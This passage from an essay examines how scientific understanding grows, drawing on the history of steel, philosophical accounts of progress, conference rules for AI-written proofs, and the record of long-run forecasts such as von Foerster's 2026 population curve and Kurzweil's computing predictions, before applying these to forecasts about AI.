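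The mistake lasted until the early nineteenth century, when the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius analysed a sample of cast iron. He found 91.53 per cent iron, 4.57 per cent manganese and 3.9 per cent carbon, which left no room for oxygen. So for about thirty years, know-how about iron improved while the leading theory of cast iron was worse than Réaumur's in one important respect.

The academicians' paper had no immediate practical use. The published version of Mokyr's chapter, *Long term economic growth and the history of technology*, quotes the historian John Harris, who called the paper "incomprehensible except to those who already knew how to make steel". The benefits came later. When Bessemer's process made brittle steel from many ores, chemists traced the fault to phosphorus, and in the late 1870s Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist found a furnace lining that removed it.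 The first sketch of the iron–carbon diagram appeared in 1899. The diagram maps the structures that form at each temperature and carbon content, so steelmakers can use it to predict the results of treatments they have never tried.

### More knowledge or more understanding

The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that science progresses when its knowledge increases. Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress*, argues that it progresses when scientists can correctly explain or predict more of the world. In one of Bird's own examples, a team counts and classifies the grains of sand on a beach. This would add to knowledge but hardly at all to understanding, and Bird accepts that the progress would be slight. Dellsén adds the example of a satirical article about the number of storks around Berlin and the number of births outside the city's hospitals, a real correlation that explains nothing about births.

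Dellsén also thinks that understanding can grow without new knowledge. In 1905 Einstein used the theory that heat is the motion of molecules to show that tiny particles in a liquid should move randomly. Many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that he had too little information to say whether this was the motion already known as Brownian motion. He arguably lacked the evidence to know either that the theory was true or that the phenomenon was real, yet his explanation was a great advance.

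Bird objects that a true belief held on bad evidence isn't progress. Dellsén replies that we can disapprove of how someone reached a result without denying the result, just as a sprinter who takes drugs does run faster. Park (2017) argues in *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* that Dellsén's criticisms of Bird fail.

The sand example is more relevant to the question of growth than Einstein's. If teams counting grains of sand doubled their total every 15 years, the number of known facts would grow exponentially while understanding barely changed. The number of publications could also grow without much gain in understanding.

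Dellsén's definition also makes the contrast between smiths and chemists less sharp. He thinks that someone who can reliably predict storms from a barometer understands the weather a little, even if they can't explain it. By that standard, an ancient smith understood steel a little if he could predict how a longer time in charcoal or a faster quench would change a blade. Some understanding of steel therefore existed before the chemists of the 1780s, so we can't date it to a single year.

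We also can't measure understanding by counting true statements. In *Understanding Scientific Progress*, Dellsén defines understanding as having an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what, and points out that a false assumption can help. The usual derivation of Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, falsely assumes that the molecules never collide. Leaving the collisions out makes it obvious that the law doesn't depend on them.

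### Rescher's logarithm

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Epistemetrics*, discusses a "Law of Logarithmic Returns", which he names after the historian Edward Gibbon. If I is the amount of information and K is the amount of important knowledge, then

K = a log I

where a is a constant. The formula follows if a new piece of information matters in proportion to how much it adds to the existing stock. The thousandth paper in a field then adds only a tenth as much as the hundredth.

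Suppose the number of papers starts at I₀ and doubles every 15 years. After t years,

K = a log I₀ + (a log 2)t/15

Important knowledge therefore grows linearly, as a field's stature did on Price's logarithmic scale. The table starts with 1,024 papers, uses logarithms to base 2 and sets a to 1. Its last column shows the result if important knowledge grew as the square root of the number of papers instead.

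| Year | Papers | Important knowledge, logarithm | Important knowledge, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 10 | 32 |
| 15 | 2,048 | 11 | 45 |
| 30 | 4,096 | 12 | 64 |
| 150 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,024 |

Rescher's formula implies that a thousandfold rise in papers over 150 years only doubles important knowledge, and that the next doubling takes 300 years. The square-root formula implies that important knowledge still grows exponentially, but more slowly than the number of papers, doubling every 30 years. Price estimated that the best work took twice as long to double as low-grade work, which fits the square-root formula rather than Rescher's logarithmic one.

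*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* reports that nineteenth-century mathematics and physics fitted the principle except in their early phases. The exception matters because science as a whole always includes young fields.

The result also depends on how we divide science into fields. About a million papers in one field give 20 units of important knowledge. The same papers divided among a thousand fields give about 10 units in each, or 10,000 in total. If the number of fields doubled every 15 years and each stayed the same size, the total would grow exponentially under Rescher's formula. He gets linear growth only by treating science as a single body of information.

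A more basic problem is how to decide what is important. If a paper's importance means the proportion it adds to the existing stock, the logarithm is true by definition and no historical evidence could count against it. Historians could judge importance instead, but a discovery can become important long after it is published. Le Coze, for example, thinks the finding that carbon dissolves in iron was of no use until chemists had corrected the mistake about oxygen.

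Physics World describes a study of citation networks that also found linear growth, at rates that changed around major discoveries. The researchers suggest that these changes can create an illusion of exponential growth. But if the rate doubled every 15 years, for example, long-run growth would be exponential. The study also defines knowledge as a reduction in uncertainty, which researchers usually measure with logarithms, so the linear growth may come partly from the measure.

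### Mokyr's case for understanding

Mokyr argues that technology could not have kept improving as it has without better understanding. He calls the knowledge of nature behind a technique its epistemic base. At its narrowest, the base is just the knowledge that the technique works. People can use such a technique for centuries, but improving it takes a lot of effort because they can't tell which changes will help or which aims are impossible. Isaac Newton, for example, put a great deal of work into alchemy, whereas nineteenth-century chemists knew enough not to try turning cheap metals into gold.

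Mokyr considers the Industrial Revolution unusual because invention did not fade after about 1800. Inventors kept improving furnaces, looms and engines, when Europe could have settled for wrought iron, cotton-spinning machines and stationary steam engines, as it had settled for the inventions of the fifteenth century. British income per person grew by about 1.1 per cent a year after 1830. In *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, Mokyr (2005) concludes that the Industrial Revolution could not have led to sustained growth without the Enlightenment. In a later book, quoted by Kling in *Ideas and Economic Growth*, he writes that without new techniques based on a better understanding of nature, growth "will inexorably grind to a halt".

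The timing is a problem for this argument. Mokyr himself accepts that few important inventions came directly from great scientific discoveries, even for some time after 1800, and that science did not have a decisive influence on production until after 1870. He answers that people's approach changed first. They asked why techniques worked, tested explanations by experiment, and shared the results in encyclopedias and at societies where manufacturers met scientists. All this made it easier to find out what other people knew.

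Mokyr's explanation is plausible, but it relies on plain facts as well as understanding. A printed catalogue of furnace designs, for example, widens the epistemic base without explaining anything. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) was the first direct test of the proposed feedback between theory and technique. It estimates the effect of that feedback on innovation in England from 1600 to 1800, a period that ends just before the growth Mokyr most wants to explain.

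Even if Mokyr is right, understanding need not have grown exponentially. Suppose it grows by one equal step every 15 years, as in Rescher's formula, and each step lets people raise income per person by 35 per cent. Incomes would then grow exponentially at 2 per cent a year, as in the United States, while understanding grew linearly.

### Proofs that their authors may not understand

The AI-written proofs of 2026 have put some mathematicians in a position similar to the early steelmakers'. A computer can check every step of a proof, but people may still not see why the theorem is true. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that it is becoming more common for AI to produce, almost entirely by itself, work comparable in quality to papers at major conferences in theoretical computer science.

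One of those conferences, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), changed its rules for 2027 in response. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its programme committee says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee worries that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

STOC's new rules limit each author to five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. All authors must be human and take responsibility for the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the problem, the result and the main ideas of the proof. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without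 considering the paper's technical merits.

The STOC committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, after about 800 in each of the previous two years. It received 1,665, even with the new limit. Measured by submissions, the field would seem to have doubled in a year, but the committee was worried that authors understood less of what they submitted.

Requiring a recorded talk is sensible, but it is a weak test of understanding. Dellsén holds that understanding something includes being able to anticipate what would happen if circumstances were different, which someone who has only memorised an explanation can't do. An author can rehearse a talk with AI's help, but would find it much harder to rehearse answers to unexpected questions. The committee describes all the rules as experiments, so it may find better tests.

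An AI-written proof can count as progress before anyone understands it, depending on how progress is defined. On Bird's account, it counts once mathematicians have good enough evidence to know that the theorem is true. On Dellsén's original account, scientists must first be able to explain or predict something new. On his later account, research need only make information public that enables people to understand more, so a published proof could count before anyone has followed it, if people could learn from it.

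### Whose understanding is growing

One person's understanding can't grow exponentially for long, because people have limited time to learn. A community can get around this limit by dividing the work. Mokyr defines a society's knowledge as everything that at least one of its members knows. If a thousand specialists each know a different subject, and another thousand then master a thousand new subjects, the society's knowledge doubles even though no specialist knows more than before. By this definition, knowledge could grow exponentially for as long as the number of specialists did.

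However, adding up what individuals know can overstate what a society understands. Around 1800, English puddlers knew that they could refine cast iron without letting it touch the burning fuel, while French chemists had a theory that implied this was impossible. Together, the two groups had enough evidence to reject the theory, but Le Coze suggests that neither knew what the other was thinking.

The answer also depends on whether machines count. Mokyr wrote in 2004 that knowledge stored in books and drawings is meaningless unless it can pass to an actual person. By that rule, a proof that no person could follow would add nothing to what society knows. But an AI system, unlike a book, can use a proof to derive further results. If it can also work out how the argument would change under different assumptions, it has the ability Dellsén associates with understanding, though philosophers may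 doubt that a machine can grasp anything in the psychological sense he intends. If such systems do count, the combined understanding of people and machines could grow as fast as companies build and improve them, even if people understood no more than before.

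## How forecasts based on long-run growth have turned out

People have been forecasting progress by extending past growth for more than a century. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that technical progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini report in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). Adams thought coal output had been doubling about every ten years, and he extended the pattern to human thought. If coal output had kept doubling at that rate after 1900, the world would have mined more than four trillion tonnes in 2025, about four times all known reserves. It mined about nine billion. Nobody can check the forecast for thought in the same way, because thought has no agreed unit.

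### The population curve that ended in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, made a forecast that was much easier to check. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola:

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

N is the population and T is the number of years left until the formula gives an infinite population. In the best fit, that date is mid-November 2026, and the formula typically differed from population estimates by only about 7 per cent. The paper argues that people who can communicate also cooperate against natural hazards, so a larger population grows faster, which is a feedback much like Kremer's.

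The exact day, Friday 13 November, was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says it was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The table compares the formula with United Nations mid-year estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
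| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The world's population was around 8.3 billion a month before the predicted date, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The forecast was far too high even allowing for its margin of error. Moving the date to 2032 and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged would still give about 27 billion people in 2025.

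For its first thirty years, though, the forecast looked too cautious. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes the population as still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had peaked decades earlier. Our World in Data puts the peak in 1963, at 2.3 per cent a year, and current growth at 0.9 per cent. (Roodman's figures put the peak in 1968.) The formula predicted growth of only 1.6 per cent in 1963, so the actual population pulled ahead. But the formula also predicted that the rate would keep rising, and by about 1975 actual growth had fallen below the predicted rate. The population's lead then took almost twenty years to disappear. Someone watching the growth rate would therefore have seen the failure coming much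 earlier than someone watching the total.

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident partly because they were extending the period their data covered by only 4 per cent. But the population had doubled fewer than five times in those 1,958 years, and the formula required infinitely many doublings in the next 68. They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. That is a good test of whether the curve had fitted the past, but all three rulers lived before birth rates fell across most of the world.

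People dispute how seriously von Foerster and his colleagues meant the forecast. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. Rocha, who discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). In Rocha's view, its larger point was that past data can't predict the future of a system that regulates itself. The paper supports this reading, since it proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. Women now have about 2.2 children on average, mostly without imposed limits. Cohen is right that the formula made no allowance for people choosing smaller families, but von Foerster and his colleagues had thought about the possibility.

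*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the formula's lack of any limit on resources. That seems wrong, because birth rates are lowest in rich countries, where food is plentiful. The paper also shows that a later date, around 2100, and an exponent of 1.17 would fit the population figures so far reasonably well, including the recent ones. But the revised curve still has the wrong shape, because it implies growth of 0.9 per cent in 1963 and 1.6 per cent now, almost the reverse of what happened.

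### Huebner's new Middle Ages

In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner predicted that the rate of innovation would fall to medieval levels by about 2024. He took about 7,200 important innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology, counted how many occurred in each period, and divided by world population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, the same as in 1600.

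Dividing by population makes a large difference. A rate of seven innovations per billion people a year meant about 45 innovations in 2005 but only about four in 1600, so the yearly number had risen more than tenfold. If the medieval rate was two per billion, the 300 million or so people alive in the early Middle Ages produced an important innovation about every 20 months. At the same rate, 8 billion people would produce 16 a year. Much of the population growth since 1873 also took place in countries where few people had the education or money to do research.

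Kurzweil objected that the list of innovations was arbitrary, which is also the main objection to his own milestone charts. The futurist John Smart argued that innovation increasingly happens inside machines, where people don't notice it. A book published in 2004 is likely to omit recent work whose importance became clear only later. This would create a false decline at the end of the series, the opposite of the distortion Schmidhuber suspected in milestone lists.

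A fair test of the main forecast would require a new list, compiled by the same rules long after 2024. Huebner's other evidence is easier to update. He found that American patents per person had peaked in 1915. That year the patent office granted about 430 patents per million Americans, including patents to foreigners. In 2019 American inventors alone received about 510 per million. Patents are a crude measure, but the decline he expected to continue had reversed.

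### Kurzweil's computers

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card is a convenient test of this forecast because it went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, or about $950 in 2001 dollars. Its speed depends on how precisely it stores each number.

| Precision | Calculations per second | Shortfall from the forecast |
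|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 | 240-fold |
| 8-bit | 6.6 × 10^14 | 30-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.3 × 10^15 | 15-fold |

These figures make the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because they leave out the computer that the card needs to run in. Most of the error came from Kurzweil's assumption that the simple calculations in a neural network would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Without that assumption, his forecast comes to 2 × 10^14 conventional calculations a second, and the card did a little under half that many at 32-bit precision. Engineers did make neural network calculations cheaper by using less precise numbers, but going from 32-bit to 4-bit made the card only 16 times faster.

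Kurzweil wrote that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's capacity would move the date by only a few years. That is true only if computing keeps improving very quickly. If computing per dollar doubled every year, a 15-fold shortfall would take about four years to make up, but if it doubled every two and a half years, it would take about ten. In a San Francisco talk reported in *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2005), he said that everything to do with information technology was doubling every 12 to 15 months. Nvidia's RTX 5090 replaced the 4090 as its top card after 27 months. It was 27 per cent faster at 32-bit precision and its list price was 25 per cent higher, so computing per dollar hardly changed. At the rate Kurzweil gave, it would have risen at least threefold.

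In the same talk he expected $1,000 of computing to have a thousand times the brain's capacity by 2030. Starting from the 5090's speed at its lowest precision, that would take about 14 doublings in five years, or one every four and a half months. He also expected computers to disappear into clothing and bodies by 2010, and devices to project images onto people's retinas, but most people were carrying phones instead.

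His forecast for supercomputers was much closer. He expected the fastest to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by 2010. The fastest machine at the end of that year reached 2.6 × 10^15 on the standard test, and no machine passed his figure until June 2013, about three years late.

Kurzweil also wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. Progress slowed, but the features were still dozens of atoms wide in 2019, and engineers have kept shrinking them. Nvidia's main data-centre chips went from about 66 million transistors per square millimetre in 2020 to 98 million in 2022, a doubling time of about three years instead of two. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. Manufacturers now stack memory cells in hundreds of layers, but most processors still have a single layer of transistors.

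Kurzweil's forecasts about AI were more accurate than his forecasts about the price of hardware. He expected neural-network calculations to become the dominant kind of computing, and they now account for most of the work that AI chips do. He expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s and then to read all the world's literature. In 2018 Google's language model BERT scored above the human baseline on a test of questions about Wikipedia articles, and companies have since trained models on a large part of everything ever written. He pointed out that once one machine has learned a skill, others can copy it, which is how companies distribute AI models today.

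But he expected much of this to come from scanning the brain, eventually with tiny robots in the bloodstream, and copying its design. Language models learned from text instead. Companies also built them without waiting for a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain, by spending billions of dollars on data centres. His forecast for AI was therefore more accurate than the forecasts of hardware prices and brain research he based it on.

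### Modis's peak

In 2002, Modis studied a similar list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that complexity was close to its maximum and would soon decline. In his 2025 paper, he explains that he had expected complexity to fall with the next milestone, around 2033, and had named AI as a candidate for that milestone.

He now counts AI as that milestone, ten years earlier than he had forecast. Although research on AI began in the 1950s, he dates it to 2023 because he dates milestones by when society began to feel their effects. He compares its importance with that of the Internet, the transistor and the printing press. His formula gives more complexity to milestones that come close together, so the early arrival counted against the decline he had forecast. His new curve peaks around the time of the AI milestone, with further milestones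 around 2050, 2085 and 2142 when he uses only the major events. He suggests the one around 2050 could combine advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

This forecast will take decades to test. If the next milestone comes around 2050, AI will have added about as much complexity as the Internet did. The first clear decline would come with the 2050 milestone, and nobody could calculate how much complexity it added until the following one arrived in about 2085. One extra milestone could also remove the peak. If a historian added one in 2026, the three-year gap would mean that AI had added more than nine times as much complexity as the Internet.

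### Why some forecasts did better

The forecasts with a definite unit were easier to score, and some were quite accurate. Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was off by three years over about a decade. Von Foerster's formula stayed within about 12 per cent of the actual population for more than thirty years. Almost no evidence could refute Adams's forecast of infinite thought or Modis's forecast of declining complexity, because we would first have to agree on what to count.

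Forecasts of narrow measures can fail too. Population is about as clear a measure as any, but the population forecast still failed once it reached far enough ahead. Some computing trends may have been easier to predict because people were working to maintain them, whereas nobody was trying to keep population growth accelerating. Kurzweil reports that Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, saw Moore's law as just "a set of industry expectations and goals". If chip companies plan their products around a trend, they have a reason to spend whatever is needed to keep it going.

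The same may be true of the Human Genome Project, which Kurzweil uses as an example of people underestimating exponential growth. Ten years into the fifteen-year project, sceptics thought it was failing, but it finished on schedule as sequencing became faster. It also had a fixed goal and a large budget. Even then, researchers had to leave out about 8 per cent of the genome, which they completed only in 2022.

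A success rate for long-run forecasts can't be calculated from these examples. Writers remember von Foerster's paper because of its absurd date, and a careful forecast that turned out roughly right would have attracted much less attention. Writers can also present a model as a forecast when they describe it. According to Gizmodo, the physicist Alessio Zaccone recently revisited von Foerster's equation and produced a scenario in which the population crashes by 2064, but he stresses that it is "not a forecast".

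### Using the long record to forecast AI

Fisher and Severini divide the debate about AI into two camps. Transformationalists expect AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks to change society profoundly, and sceptics doubt that it will. Some transformationalists, including Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while others think it is only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, says it depends on whether present trends continue and whether superintelligence is technically possible. Fisher and Severini argue that the camps disagree less about how AI works than about how technology has changed in the past and how far ahead anyone can predict. They conclude that AI researchers aren't the only relevant experts, and that those who call the change inevitable have a heavy burden of proof.

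The failed forecasts support their case against inevitability. Von Foerster's curve fit its data better and over a longer period than most AI trends do, but people's decisions about having children still broke it. Rocha's argument about self-regulating systems also applies to AI, since governments and companies can respond to it in ways that can't be predicted from a curve fitted to past data. But the failures are much weaker evidence against Bostrom's position, which already allows for trends to break.

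There are also good reasons to consider the long record. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) agrees with Davidson that slower population growth ended hyperbolic growth, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. If that is right, the 2026 forecast failed for a specific reason that might not apply to an economy in which machines do the research. Someone who ignores the long record and expects 2 per cent growth to continue is also extrapolating, from about 150 years in one country. Someone who had done the same in 1700 would have missed the Industrial Revolution.

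The long record can therefore show that growth rates have changed enormously before, and suggest what might make them change again. It can't show whether or when AI will replace human researchers. Roodman's median date of 2047 comes from the same family of curves as von Foerster's, and it will hold only if the same kind of feedback resumes. Evidence about whether it will has to come from AI itself. Since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs seriously weaken the case of sceptics who doubted that AI could do such work, but they couldn't have been predicted from data on medieval population growth.

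Forecasts about AI may also affect their own chances of coming true. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people would race to build superintelligent machines because being first would be so valuable. Fisher and Severini point out that believing in a coming transformation adds to the pressure to race. Von Foerster hoped his forecast would persuade people to prevent what it described, but a company that believes Vinge's forecast has a reason to make it come true sooner.
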